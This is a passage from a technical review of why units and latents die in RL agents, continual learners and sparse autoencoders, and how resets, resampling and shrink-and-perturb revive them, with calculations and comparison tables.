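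He tested the rule that a unit's risk of dying grows with the learning rate times its number of inputs, in three kinds of network. In his Breakout agents, each unit in the first trained layer has 3,136 inputs and each unit in the second has 64. The first layer lost a median of 75% of its units and the second lost 27%. This fits the rule, but another explanation, that ReLU layers gradually acquire more negative weights, also predicts greater losses in the first layer. Dividing the first layer's learning rate by 49, the ratio of the two input counts, kept more of its units alive.

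The image classifiers gave a more direct measurement. Norton varied the number of inputs, d, and measured how fast the learning rate had to fall to keep the same number of units alive. If the learning rate has to fall as 1/dᵃ, the rule predicts a = 1, while random cancellation predicts a = 0.5. He found 1.158, or 0.923 without the widest layer. Both results rule out 0.5, although they come from one task and an experiment he designed after seeing earlier results.

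The same test failed in SAEs, where Norton got an exponent of 0.670 after deciding in advance that 0.7 to 1.3 would count as a pass. He then found a flaw in the design. He had made the smaller inputs by random projection, which spreads an activation evenly over its components, but had left the full-size inputs in GPT-2's own coordinates, where a few components can dominate. A step under Adam moves a pre-activation by up to αΣⱼ|xⱼ|, and this sum is smaller when a few components account for most of the vector's length. Rotating the full-size inputs at random raised the exponent to 0.971. The correction makes sense, but he made it after the test had failed, and the relation was weaker in SAEs with more than eight latents per input.

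A high learning rate can kill latents, whatever the exact rule. Tripling it did so in Norton's SAEs, which were trained on unaltered GPT-2 activations. The evidence from Simon and colleagues is less clear. They write that on simulated data the learning rate alone can raise the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, with or without centring. But in the results they cite, under 6% of latents were dead at every learning rate when the data were centred. Without centring, more than 84% were dead at every rate except the highest, where the share was lower.

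### Muon, Signum and plain gradient descent

Some practitioners report in online discussions that two other optimisers, Muon and Signum, reduced the number of dead latents in their SAEs and roughly halved training time. Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that it is equally strong in every direction. Signum moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the running average of its gradient. The reports don't include controlled comparisons. One practitioner who used Muon to train several stacked SAE layers still saw dead latents accumulate until he lowered the learning rate.

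If Signum does help, that is further evidence that drift is not the main cause of latent death. The sign of an average does not change as the average fades, so Signum keeps moving a silent latent by a full α per step for hundreds of steps. Some of that movement might even revive latents, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Published results on the Muon optimizer are mixed. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that autoencoders on language-model activations trained up to five times faster with Muon than with Adam, but this result does not address dead latents. *Aurora* (2026) found that Muon can leave units effectively dead in ordinary networks. Its updates split the units into two groups, one receiving a normal share of the update and the other almost none. U-NorMuon, a variant that evens out the shares, left no units in the second group and lowered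 the validation loss.

Plain SGD uses neither of Adam's running averages. A lower loss under Adam does not always mean better features. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) compared the two optimizers on an autoencoder with no decoder. At the highest learning rate, Adam reached a loss nearly 50% lower than SGD's, but its features were about equally good. SGD also performed about equally well across a thousandfold range of learning rates. That may not apply to a standard SAE, which has a different objective, and Bricken and colleagues found plain SGD more sensitive to the learning rate than SGD with momentum, which they recommend for initial training.

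### Death from the sparsity penalty

Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU SAE on a layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5. No latents were dead at the start, but about 80% died during training with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1. Because centring had removed the offset, this is good evidence that the penalty can kill latents on its own.

A short calculation shows which latents are at risk. Let a be the length of an activation along a latent's decoder direction that the other latents leave unexplained. If the latent outputs z, its part of the loss is

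(a − z)² + λz

The best output is z = a − λ/2 when a is above λ/2, and zero otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest with a latent dead if its feature is always weaker than λ/2, or if other latents already reconstruct that feature almost completely. If such a latent is revived without lowering the penalty, training will tend to silence it again.

Other latents die before they have had time to learn. A random decoder direction explains little of any activation, so *a* is small at first and the penalty pushes the output down, even if the latent could have found a useful feature later. In its account of the ultra-low-frequency cluster, Anthropic attributes this kind of early death to the penalty. Raising the penalty gradually should help these latents, but not those whose features are too weak to survive the penalty at its final level. Gao and colleagues did this over the first 5% of training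 for the ReLU SAEs they trained on GPT-4 as a baseline. These SAEs generally had few dead latents, about as many as their TopK SAEs or fewer, so an L1 penalty doesn't always kill many latents.

An SAE can also have fewer dead latents at the same time as it becomes less sparse. Simon and colleagues trained centred JumpReLU SAEs on AlphaFold3 and Evo1 that had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents were active on each input, against a target of 64. Counts of dead latents are therefore comparable only between SAEs with a similar L0, the average number of latents active per input.

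### Losing the competition for TopK places

In a TopK SAE, latents that win places early improve and go on winning. Wang and colleagues varied both k and the size of the dictionary. On the residual stream of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the shares of dead latents after training were:

| k | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 64 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
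| 128 | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% |

A shortage of places cannot explain this. Even with k = 32 and the largest dictionary, 10 million tokens provide 320 million places, an average of nearly 4,900 per latent, but these are shared very unevenly. Growing the dictionary fourfold at k = 32 still raised the number of live latents from about 12,000 to 25,300.

k has the same effect in SAEs trained on other kinds of data. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from a Gemini model, and the share of dead latents fell from 29% at k = 64 to 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. These counts were made after training, so they include both latents that stopped firing during training and latents that never fired. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) tracked the share of live latents during training. SAEs with a lower k took much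 longer to recover their dead latents, and some never recovered all of them, even with an extra loss designed to revive them.

*SynthSAEBench* found a similar problem in two variants of TopK that also used a reviving loss. The number of dead latents rose when only 15 latents were active per input. Many of these dead latents still fired, but too rarely to count as alive, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution in which they contributed little.

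### Telling the causes apart in a training log

The total number of dead latents is not enough to identify a cause, because deaths and revivals can cancel out, as they do during collateral death. It is more useful to log when each latent last fired, its largest recent pre-activation and how far its weights have moved since it went silent. The typical patterns are:

| Cause | When latents go silent | Other signs |
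|---|---|---|
| Large offset or uneven variance | Before the first step | An untrained SAE already has many dead latents |
| Steps too large | Often within the first few dozen steps | A lower learning rate prevents most of the deaths |
| Stale momentum | Steadily, long after k and the penalty have settled | Latents fire briefly after a long silence, then go silent for good |
| L1 penalty | As the penalty takes effect | Outputs shrink before the latents die |
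| Competition for TopK places | As other latents grow stronger, or when k falls | Pre-activations are positive but never among the k largest |

Bricken and colleagues describe the pattern for stale momentum and contrast it with what they saw when they used SGD with too low a learning rate. In that case, the number of dead units jumped suddenly as k approached its final value, then levelled off. Those units had moved too slowly to find a useful direction while all units were still active. A low learning rate is therefore not always the safe choice if k falls during training.

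These patterns can overlap. A firmer test is to restart from a checkpoint saved before the latents died and change one setting at a time, by replacing Adam with SparseAdam, halving the learning rate, halving the penalty or doubling k. If the deaths largely stop, that setting was probably involved, though lowering the learning rate also weakens the effect of stale momentum.

### Causes of death across the three fields

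The table below covers standard agents, continual learners, and SAEs trained on a fixed stream of activations. A cause is marked "shown" if changing it changed the number of silent units in at least one experiment, "plausible" if it could apply but lacks a clear test, and "absent" if the usual setup does not contain it.

| Cause | Reinforcement learning | Continual learning | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
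| Large offset | Shown, in agents with frozen encoders | Shown, in the first layer during the first task | Shown |
| Variance in too few directions | Plausible | Plausible | Shown, at the start of training on Evo1 |
| Out-of-date running averages in the optimiser | Plausible | Shown, in TopK classifiers and after task switches | Shown, in one very large SAE |
| Learning rate too high | Shown, in one layer of Breakout agents | Plausible | Shown, though the link to the number of inputs is less certain |
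| Sparsity penalty | Absent | Absent | Shown |
| Competition for TopK places | Absent | Absent, except in networks that use TopK | Shown |
| Changing targets or tasks | Shown | Shown | Absent |

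## Giving dead units new weights

Gradient descent cannot revive a latent that never fires, but a training program can overwrite its weights. Researchers have done this in dictionary learning since at least 2006, and plasticity researchers have developed similar methods for agents and classifiers. The methods differ in which units they replace, what direction they give the new weights, how much the replacement changes the output, and how they handle the optimiser's running averages.

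### Unused atoms in K-SVD

K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, learns a dictionary of directions, called atoms, without an encoder. It alternates between two steps. First it holds the dictionary fixed and searches for a few atoms that together reconstruct each signal, such as a small patch of an image. Then it updates the atoms one by one, fitting each to the part of the signals using it that the other atoms don't reconstruct. An atom that no signal uses therefore has nothing to fit.

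In dictionary learning, the usual remedy for a rarely used atom is to replace it with the signal that the dictionary reconstructs worst, scaled to length one. K-SVD users can also replace one of two nearly identical atoms this way. The rule assumes that all atoms matter about equally, so that a rarely used one wastes space. That is a poor assumption for a language model, which may have many important but rare features.

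Irofti, in *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning*, tested several rules on 2,048 image patches. He found that once an atom fell out of use, no signal ever picked it up again. The typical reconstruction errors after 50 rounds of K-SVD were:

| Atoms | No replacement | Random atom | Worst patch, during the update | Worst patches, after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0294 | 0.0267 | 0.0191 | 0.0194 |
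| 512 | 0.0257 | 0.0177 | 0.0123 | 0.0110 |

Quadrupling the number of atoms lowered the error by 13% without replacement and by 43% with replacement after each update. But Irofti measured the error on the same patches that supplied the new atoms, and an atom copied from a patch reconstructs that patch perfectly. The results show that replacement puts idle atoms to use, but they don't show that the new atoms match any real structure. With one of the three other algorithms he tried, replacing atoms during the update slightly raised the error in the two largest dictionaries.

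### ReDo

ReDo applies the same idea to agents, but gives units random weights instead of copying data. In most of their Atari experiments, Sokar and colleagues ran these steps every 1,000 training steps:

1. Compute each hidden unit's dormancy score on a batch of 64 inputs.
2. For every unit that scores at most τ, draw new incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training.
3. Set the unit's outgoing weights to zero.

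Because the third step sets its outgoing weights to zero, the new unit has no effect on the output at first. It can still learn, because the gradient for an outgoing weight is the unit's output times the error signal from the next layer. If the unit fires, its outgoing weights move away from zero, and its incoming weights then receive a gradient too. When Sokar and colleagues used random outgoing weights instead, agents scored lower.

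The researchers tested ReDo on 17 Atari games, varying how many training steps an agent takes for each step it plays. More training per step normally produces more dormant units. It made the scores of ordinary agents collapse, but agents with ReDo benefited from it. Making the network up to four times wider did not replace ReDo, because about the same percentage of units went dormant. The recycled units had to be dormant ones, because performance collapsed when the researchers recycled random units or the most active ones.

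ReDo greatly reduced the number of dormant units but did not eliminate them. On four simulated robots, scores stayed roughly the same. Sokar and colleagues suspect that those networks had more capacity than they needed. When they halved the width of the network for one robot, the average score was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without, but the uncertainty on each figure was larger than the difference.

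Later work also found that reducing dormancy does not always prevent other symptoms of plasticity loss. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), ReDo kept dormancy near zero in agents trained with PPO, but another symptom appeared on some tasks. In *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) instead reduced dormancy by gradually deleting small weights, and their agents were competitive with agents that used explicit remedies such as ReDo.

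### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues replace a few units at every training step instead of checking from time to time. They rank units by a utility score. If unit i has output hᵢ, average output h̄ᵢ, incoming weights wᵢⱼ and outgoing weights vᵢₖ, the score is a running average of

yᵢ = |hᵢ − h̄ᵢ| · Σₖ |vᵢₖ| / Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

The outgoing weights measure how strongly the next layer uses the unit. Subtracting its average output gives a unit with constant output a score of zero, because a bias in the next layer could replace it. Dividing by the incoming weights favours units that can change quickly, since a training step of a given size alters small weights proportionally more.

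After each gradient step, the algorithm draws new incoming weights for the units with the lowest utility. It sets their outgoing weights to zero and adds each old unit's average contribution to the biases of the next layer, which softens the change. The replacement rate ρ sets how many units it replaces. With ρ = 0.0001 and 2,000 units in a layer, it replaces one unit every five steps.

A new unit has zero outgoing weights and therefore zero utility, so the algorithm would immediately replace it. To prevent this, the algorithm exempts units from replacement until they reach a certain age, which was 100 steps in the Continual ImageNet experiments.

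Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With continual backpropagation, the networks had almost no dead units and their accuracy did not decline. On Continual ImageNet, accuracy was higher after 5,000 tasks than on the first task. In a small regression problem, choosing units by the full score also worked better than choosing them at random or by any one part of the score. Sokar and colleagues got similar results from this score and their own when they recycled the same number of units on the same schedule, so the details of the score may matter less for reinforcement learning agents.

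Replacing units helps an agent only when lost plasticity is limiting it. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on TD3, a standard training method, in simulated robots. The paper suggests that those agents needed more stability rather than more plasticity.

### Resampling in sparse autoencoders

The method that Bricken and colleagues developed at Anthropic in 2023 is closer to K-SVD, because it takes the new directions from the data. They trained for a million steps with 8,192 tokens in each batch, and resampled as follows:

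1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these chances, scale it to length one and use it as the decoder direction.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder weights, but with 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder weights. Set the encoder bias to zero.
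6. Reset Adam's values for every weight and bias that has changed.

The window of 12,500 steps covers about 102 million tokens, ten times the usual 10 million, so a latent that rarely fires is much less likely to lose its weights by mistake. The last resampling comes a tenth of the way through training, which leaves the new latents plenty of time to learn, but a latent that dies later gets no new weights.

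Step 3 is much more likely to select badly reconstructed inputs. The loss is mostly squared error, so an input whose error vector is twice as long has about four times the loss and, because the selection probability depends on the square of the loss, about 16 times the chance of selection. If a few corrupted or very unusual tokens have huge errors, many dead latents could receive copies of the same token.

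Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the loss and increased the number of latents that were probably interpretable. It worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. They describe their evidence for such design choices as anecdotal and give no rigorous comparison. Resampling also caused sudden spikes in the loss, and training diverged when they resampled too often.

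A variant in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* copies residuals instead of inputs. A residual, x − x̂, is the part of an activation that the SAE has failed to reconstruct. At regular intervals during the first 80% of training, the program picks a random input for each dead latent and scales its residual to length one. This vector becomes the latent's decoder direction, 0.1 times it becomes the encoder weights, and the bias starts at zero. Unlike an input, which live latents already mostly represent, a residual contains only what they miss, including noise.

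In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) also copies residuals but makes several riskier choices. His program resets any latent that has fired fewer than five times in about 256,000 tokens, which by chance alone would reset about 88% of the latents that fire once per 100,000 tokens. The encoder weights start at full length, because his encoder is always the transpose of the decoder. As he describes the rule, all dead latents also copy the same residual, the largest in the current batch. This would make the reset latents identical in an ordinary SAE, but in his design each latent can write to only some components of the activation, so latents with different sets of components get different weights.

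### One reset in numbers

The length of the new encoder weights determines how much a reset changes the reconstruction. Suppose centred activations have 4,096 components and length 64, and each live latent's encoder weights have length one. On an input x₀, the SAE leaves a residual of length 32 at right angles to its reconstruction, so the squared error is 32² = 1,024, a quarter of the input's squared length.

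With Anthropic's method, the new decoder direction is x₀/64 and the encoder weights are 0.2 times that. On x₀ the latent outputs 0.2 × 64 = 12.8, so the reconstruction moves by 12.8 along x₀. The residual has a component of 1,024/64 = 16 in that direction, and the new squared error is

1,024 − 2 × 12.8 × 16 + 12.8² = 778

On an unrelated input, the cosine with x₀ is typically about 1/64 in either direction. The latent then outputs about 0.2 on half of such inputs and nothing on the rest. The same calculation for other choices gives:

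| New latent | Output on x₀ | Squared error on x₀ (1,024 before) | Typical output on an unrelated input, when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input, encoder length 0.2 | 12.8 | 778 | 0.2 |
| Copy of the input, encoder length 1 | 64 | 3,072 | 1 |
| Copy of the residual, encoder length 0.1 | 3.2 | 829 | 0.1 |

At full length, the latent adds a second copy of the input, which triples the error on the input it should help with. The copied residual removes nearly as much error as the short copy of the input but moves the output only a quarter as far.

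Resetting one latent hardly affects the reconstruction of other inputs, but resetting thousands at once has a noticeable effect. Suppose Anthropic's method resets 10,000 latents in a ReLU SAE, using inputs in unrelated directions. About 5,000 of the reset latents fire on any given input, and together they move the reconstruction by about 21, a third of the input's length. If the SAE had reconstructed the input well, with a squared error of 256, the squared error rises to about 575. This may be why Bricken and colleagues saw spikes in the loss. Resetting the latents in several smaller groups should make the spikes smaller.

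In a TopK SAE, most of these weak outputs would not rank among the k largest, so they would do no harm. But the new latent may never rank high enough to fire. If 64 live latents share the reconstruction of x₀ equally, each outputs about 6.9. A new latent with an output of 12.8 would fire, but one with an output of 3.2 may not fire even on the input that supplied its weights, and would then be dead again from its first step. A TopK SAE may therefore need encoder weights with a larger norm after a reset than a ReLU SAE does.

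### The four choices compared

| Method | Units replaced | New direction | Immediate change in output | Adam's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD replacement | Atoms that few signals use | Worst-reconstructed signal | Removes the old atom's small contribution | Does not use Adam |
| ReDo | Dormancy score at most τ | Random | Removes the old unit's small contribution | No step for them in the published algorithm |
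| Continual backpropagation | A fixed share with the lowest utility | Random | Removes the old unit's contribution, except its average | Cleared, along with the step count |
| Bricken and colleagues | Silent for 12,500 steps | Badly reconstructed input | Small for each latent, large for thousands | Cleared |
| *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* | Silent since the last check | Residual of a random input | Smaller | No step for them in the published algorithm |
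| Mendoza-Smith | Fewer than five firings since the last check | Largest residual in the batch | Large, with full-length encoder weights | No step for them in the published rule |

ReDo's zeroed outgoing weights do not transfer directly to an SAE. A latent's outgoing weights are its decoder direction, which most SAE recipes hold at length one, and a zero vector cannot be rescaled to that length. Setting the direction to zero once and letting training restore it does not help much. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and 4,096 components, Adam's first step produces a decoder direction about 0.013 long. Normalization then makes it nearly 80 times longer, so zeroing limits the latent's effect on the SAE's output for only one step.

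Even without the length constraint, setting the decoder direction to zero would prevent the encoder from learning to reduce the reconstruction error. The encoder's gradient contains the factor λ − 2dᵢ · (x − x̂). If dᵢ is zero, only the L1 penalty term λ remains, which pushes the latent's activation towards zero. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so the encoder would receive no gradient. The latent would add nothing to the output itself, but it could still change the output by taking one of the k places from a useful latent. Small encoder weights are a better way to limit a new latent's initial effect, because the latent already has a decoder direction to learn from.

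Selecting units by utility is a more serious problem. If a latent outputs z on a small fraction q of tokens and zero elsewhere, its average distance from its mean output is about 2qz, so its utility is roughly proportional to how often it fires. A latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens has about a thousandth of the utility of an equally strong one that fires once per 100, even though each may be the only latent for its feature.

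Continual backpropagation also keeps replacing units when none are dead. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, a replacement rate of 0.0001 means about 3.3 replacements per step, or 328,000 over 100,000 steps, which is ten for every latent. Once the algorithm had replaced the dead latents, it would start replacing the live ones that fire least often. Protecting new latents for 100 steps would not prevent this, because at 4,096 tokens per batch those steps cover only about 410,000 tokens. A latent whose feature occurs once per million tokens has a 66% chance of not firing in that time.

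ReDo has the same weakness at τ = 0.1, because its score also depends on average output. Sokar and colleagues and Dohare and colleagues tested agents, classifiers and regression networks, not SAEs, so the size of the damage to a dictionary is predicted from this arithmetic, not measured. For an SAE, it is safer to replace only latents that have been completely silent over a long window.

### What Adam does after a reset

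Resetting Adam's running averages matters most for units that have fired recently. For a latent that has not fired for 12,500 steps, both averages have decayed almost to zero, so resetting them changes very little.

The step count matters more. Adam's averages start at zero, which would make them too small early in training, so Adam corrects them by an amount that depends on the number of steps so far. Late in training this correction has all but vanished. If a program clears the averages but leaves the count alone, and a reset weight then receives a steady gradient, the size of its steps relative to the learning rate α is:

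| Step after the reset | Averages cleared, old count kept | Averages and count cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2α | α |
| 12 | 6.6α | α |
| 100 | 3.2α | α |

A new latent would therefore receive oversized updates for hundreds of steps, just when it can most easily die again. Dohare and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate step count for every weight and resetting it to zero at each replacement. Standard versions of Adam keep one count for a whole weight matrix, so resetting it for a single latent takes custom code. Lowering the learning rate for the reset latents for a few hundred steps should work about as well.

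### Resetting single weights

Some plasticity researchers reset individual weights instead of whole units. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) describes one such method, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues proposed in 2025. It scores every weight in a network and replaces a proportion of the least useful ones with either a random draw or the mean of the starting distribution.

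This makes sense for a partly useful unit because it keeps the weights that work. A dead latent's gradients are all zero, so they cannot identify any weights worth keeping. Resetting a few weights at random may leave its pre-activations negative on every input. Setting all its encoder weights to their starting mean, which is usually zero, would make its pre-activation equal to its bias on every input, so it could not detect anything. A fully dead latent needs a new direction, which requires replacing its whole row of encoder weights.

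### When the cause of death is still present

A reset changes one latent's weights but leaves the data, the loss and the optimiser as they were. If one of those caused the latent to die, the reset latent will probably die too.

When the offset is large, new random weights are as likely to produce a dead latent as the original ones were. In an uncentred TopK SAE at γ = 8, Simon and colleagues' formula predicts that 97% of the replacements would never fire. Those that did fire would mainly be the ones that respond most strongly to the average activation, and they would make it even harder for the next batch of random latents to enter the top k.

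Copying inputs avoids this problem but creates another. At γ = 8, two typical uncentred activations have a cosine of about 0.98, because both consist mostly of the mean. A latent copied from one input would fire on nearly all inputs and write mostly the mean. The count of dead latents would fall, but the new latents would be near-duplicates. In a ReLU SAE, a thousand of them with Anthropic's encoder length of 0.2 could together write a vector nearly 200 times as long as the input. Bricken and colleagues avoid most of this problem by starting c at the geometric median of the data. In an SAE with a large offset, the activations have to be centred before latents are resampled.

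Too strong an L1 penalty or too high a learning rate can also kill the new latent, as it did the old one. Bricken and colleagues saw more dead latents with small batches and with repetitive data, such as when they took too many tokens from each document, and resampling doesn't fix either problem.

Mendoza-Smith's results may show a cause of dead latents that a reset cannot remove. In one test, each latent could write to 200 of an activation's 512 components. When he chose the components at random for each latent, 0.7% of latents were dead on 5,000 held-out tokens. When he divided the components into separate blocks and assigned each latent to one block, 6.2% were dead, although both SAEs used the same resampling rule. A reset cannot move a latent to another block. But under the rule he describes, all the dead latents in a block would have received identical weights, so the reset itself may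 have contributed to the higher rate.

Logging what happens to latents after a reset can reveal such failures. If most of them are dead again at the next check, further resets will mainly disturb the live latents, and it makes more sense to look for the cause. If the reset latents never fire, the cause may be a large offset or encoder weights too small in norm for the latents to rank in the TopK. If they fire for a while and then stop, the cause is more likely the learning rate or the sparsity penalty.

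## Shrinking and perturbing all the weights

Resets change only the units judged useless. Shrink-and-perturb, another method from plasticity research, scales every weight in the network towards zero and adds random noise. It therefore needs no rule for deciding which units are dead, but in an SAE it disturbs the live latents as much as the dead ones.

### The warm-start problem

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, proposed the method for networks whose training data arrive in instalments. A warm start saves computation by keeping the current weights and training on the enlarged dataset. Ash and Adams trained an image classifier on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs and then on all of them. With the Adam optimiser, it classified 74.4% of unseen photographs correctly, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on all the photographs from random weights. Both fitted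 their training images equally well, so the warm start had harmed generalisation. Even a few passes through the first half of the data did some harm.

Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting afresh. The remedy that kept most of the saving was to change each weight θ before every new round of training:

θ ← sθ + noise

The shrink factor s lies between 0 and 1. Ash and Adams took the noise from a freshly initialised network and multiplied it by a small noise scale. When they supplied CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images, s = 0.6 with a noise scale of 0.01 matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch and took much less time.

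"On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training" attributes the benefit of shrinking to more balanced gradients. A trained classifier is confident about images it has seen, so those images produce small gradients and new images dominate the updates. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by a factor s between 0 and 1 multiplies the final scores by sᴸ. This keeps the top-scoring class the same but makes the network less confident, so the old images again produce sizeable gradients. Adding noise without shrinking did not fully close the gap in test accuracy with a freshly initialised network, and it made training much slower.

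### Pulling weights back to their starting values

Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, proposed a continuous relative called L2 Init. It adds a penalty for moving away from the starting weights θ₀:

L + β‖θ − θ₀‖²

Under plain SGD with learning rate α, each step becomes

θ ← (1 − 2αβ)θ + 2αβθ₀ − α∇L

The first term shrinks the weights, and the second adds back a little of the starting weights, whereas shrink-and-perturb adds fresh noise. Weights that the loss no longer depends on drift back to their starting values. The method worked much worse when Kumar and colleagues replaced the fixed target with a new random one at every step. An ordinary L2 penalty, which pulls weights towards zero, kept less plasticity than this method on three of their five problems.

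### Later comparisons

Shrink-and-perturb usually beats doing nothing. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) found that it trained a CIFAR-100 classifier faster and to higher accuracy than retraining from scratch did. In *CoPeP* (2026), which repeatedly updated protein language models with new data, it was one of several methods that outperformed continued training alone, although replaying old data worked best. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) used a version of it to grow small language models into larger ones and got the best results with shrink factors of about 0.2 to 0.4.

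It seldom wins against newer methods. Kumar and colleagues found that it reduced plasticity loss on all five of their problems but consistently performed worse than L2 Init. Nakatsuka and Kubo tuned the learning rate and strength of each method on three runs per setting. The best average accuracies during training were:

| Method | Continual ImageNet | MNIST with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 75.0% | 78.8% |
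| Shrink-and-perturb | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| Continual backpropagation | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| ReDo | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| L2 penalty | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| L2 Init | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Centring with restricted biases | 92.3% | 85.0% |

These comparisons may underrate the original method. Kumar and colleagues tried no shrink factor below 0.99, so they did not test anything close to the single large shrink that Ash and Adams used. In addition, accuracy during training mainly measures how fast a network fits images it is trained on repeatedly, whereas Ash and Adams wanted to improve accuracy on unseen images.

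In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on unseen images and found that ReDo and continual backpropagation performed poorly overall. Their own method replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. It beat shrink-and-perturb in most tests, including one where a small language model moved from one body of text to a larger mixture, even though they tuned shrink-and-perturb carefully and did not tune their own method. The method does not carry over directly to an SAE, because 32,768 latents cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions.

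### Why shrinking cannot revive a latent

An SAE trained in a single pass over a long stream of text has little opportunity to overfit, so the generalisation gap that Ash and Adams closed should hardly arise. Their method, shrink-and-perturb, could still be useful if it revived dead latents, but no published study appears to have tested it on an SAE. The analysis below is therefore a derivation, not an experimental result.

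Multiplying a latent's encoder weights and bias by s gives

s wᵢ · (x − c) + s bᵢ = s pᵢ

Shrinking keeps negative pre-activations negative and doesn't change which k pre-activations are largest, so a latent that was dead under ReLU or TopK stays dead, and only the noise can revive it.

This holds only if the program shrinks the right parameters. Halving c as well would restore half of the offset that centring removed. In a JumpReLU SAE, the thresholds have to shrink with the weights, or latents whose pre-activations were just above them would go silent. Shrinking the biases alone could revive latents that a negative bias keeps silent, but it would also make live latents fire more often.

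Shrinking the weights can worsen reconstruction even when it changes no signs. If the SAE holds its decoder directions at length one, halving the encoder weights and biases halves every latent's output. An SAE that had reconstructed x − c perfectly would then recover only half of it, leaving a squared error equal to a quarter of the squared length of x − c. This error lies along directions the live latents already represent, so until their outputs recover, it would push any revived latent towards those directions and away from features the dictionary lacks.

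### How much noise it takes

Suppose activations have 768 components and a length of √768, or about 28, and each latent's encoder weight vector has length one. A dead latent's highest pre-activation on any input is −2. Shrinking with s = 0.5 raises this to −1. Adding independent noise with standard deviation ν to each weight then changes the pre-activation by a random amount with standard deviation 28ν. For ν = 0.01, that standard deviation is 0.28, so the latent fires on that input only if the noise is at least 3.6 standard deviations above zero. This happens about 0.02% of the time.

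The same noise turns the live latents. Each row of encoder weights now consists of its old direction at length 0.5 and a random vector of length 0.28, almost at right angles to it. Its cosine with the old direction is

0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.87

Tripling the noise to 0.03 raises the chance of revival to about 11% but lowers the cosine to about 0.5. Changing the shrink factor cannot improve this trade-off, because both quantities depend only on r, the length of the noise divided by s. The cosine is 1/√(1 + r²), and the chance of revival on that input is Φ(−2/r).

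The table applies the same calculation to settings from the literature. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) used shrink-and-perturb on a fixed dataset, keeping s at 0.4 and the noise scale at 0.1. The reinforcement-learning library *Plasticine* mixes the current weights with newly drawn ones in proportions that add up to 1, so it uses only one parameter.

| Setting | Shrink factor | Noise per weight | Cosine of live latents with old direction | Chance of revival on best input |
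|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Adams | 0.6 | 0.0004 | Over 0.999 | Practically zero |
| *When Does Re-initialization Work?* | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.97 | Practically zero |
| Example with less noise | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.02% |
| *Plasticine*, equal mix | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.71 | 2% |
| Example with more noise | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 11% |

The settings that worked for image classifiers would leave this latent dead.

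Looking at a single input understates the chance of revival, because noise gives the latent a partly new direction and other inputs may align with it better. Suppose that centred activations vary equally in every direction and that the latent is silent because its bias is −6.26. Its highest pre-activation over 100,000 inputs is then about −2, as before. After shrink-and-perturb, it fires on a fraction Φ(−6.26 × cosine) of inputs, which is about one in 46 million with the smaller noise and one in 1,600 with the larger. The cosine has to fall below about 0.68 for the latent to fire even once per 100,000 inputs, and noise that strong turns the live latents just as far.

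Live latents also become less selective. In this example, a latent with a bias of −3 fires by chance on 0.13% of inputs, but on 0.43% after adding the smaller noise and 6% after adding the larger. If all 32,768 latents in a ReLU SAE were like this, the average number active would rise from 44 to about 140 with the smaller noise and about 2,000 with the larger.

Further training would repair some of the damage. Frequently active latents would recover first, while a latent that fires once per million tokens would receive a gradient only about once every 244 batches of 4,096 tokens. Rare features, which are the hardest to find, would therefore be most at risk. Resetting only long-silent latents avoids this damage.

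### Small changes at every step

*Plasticine* also offers a soft version that slightly shrinks and perturbs the weights after every training step. This looks more promising for an SAE because gradients can keep repairing the live latents while the dead ones drift. Kumar and colleagues found that a shrink factor of 0.9999 and a noise scale of 0.01 worked best with Adam on four of their five problems. With those values, a dead latent's old weights would shrink to 14% of their original size after 20,000 steps and the accumulated noise would have a length of about 0.7, making the latent almost a new random one.

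Rare latents would still drift between firings. A latent that fires once per million tokens would accumulate noise for about 244 steps, lowering its cosine similarity with its direction at the last firing to about 0.99. It is unclear whether the gradient from one firing could undo that drift.

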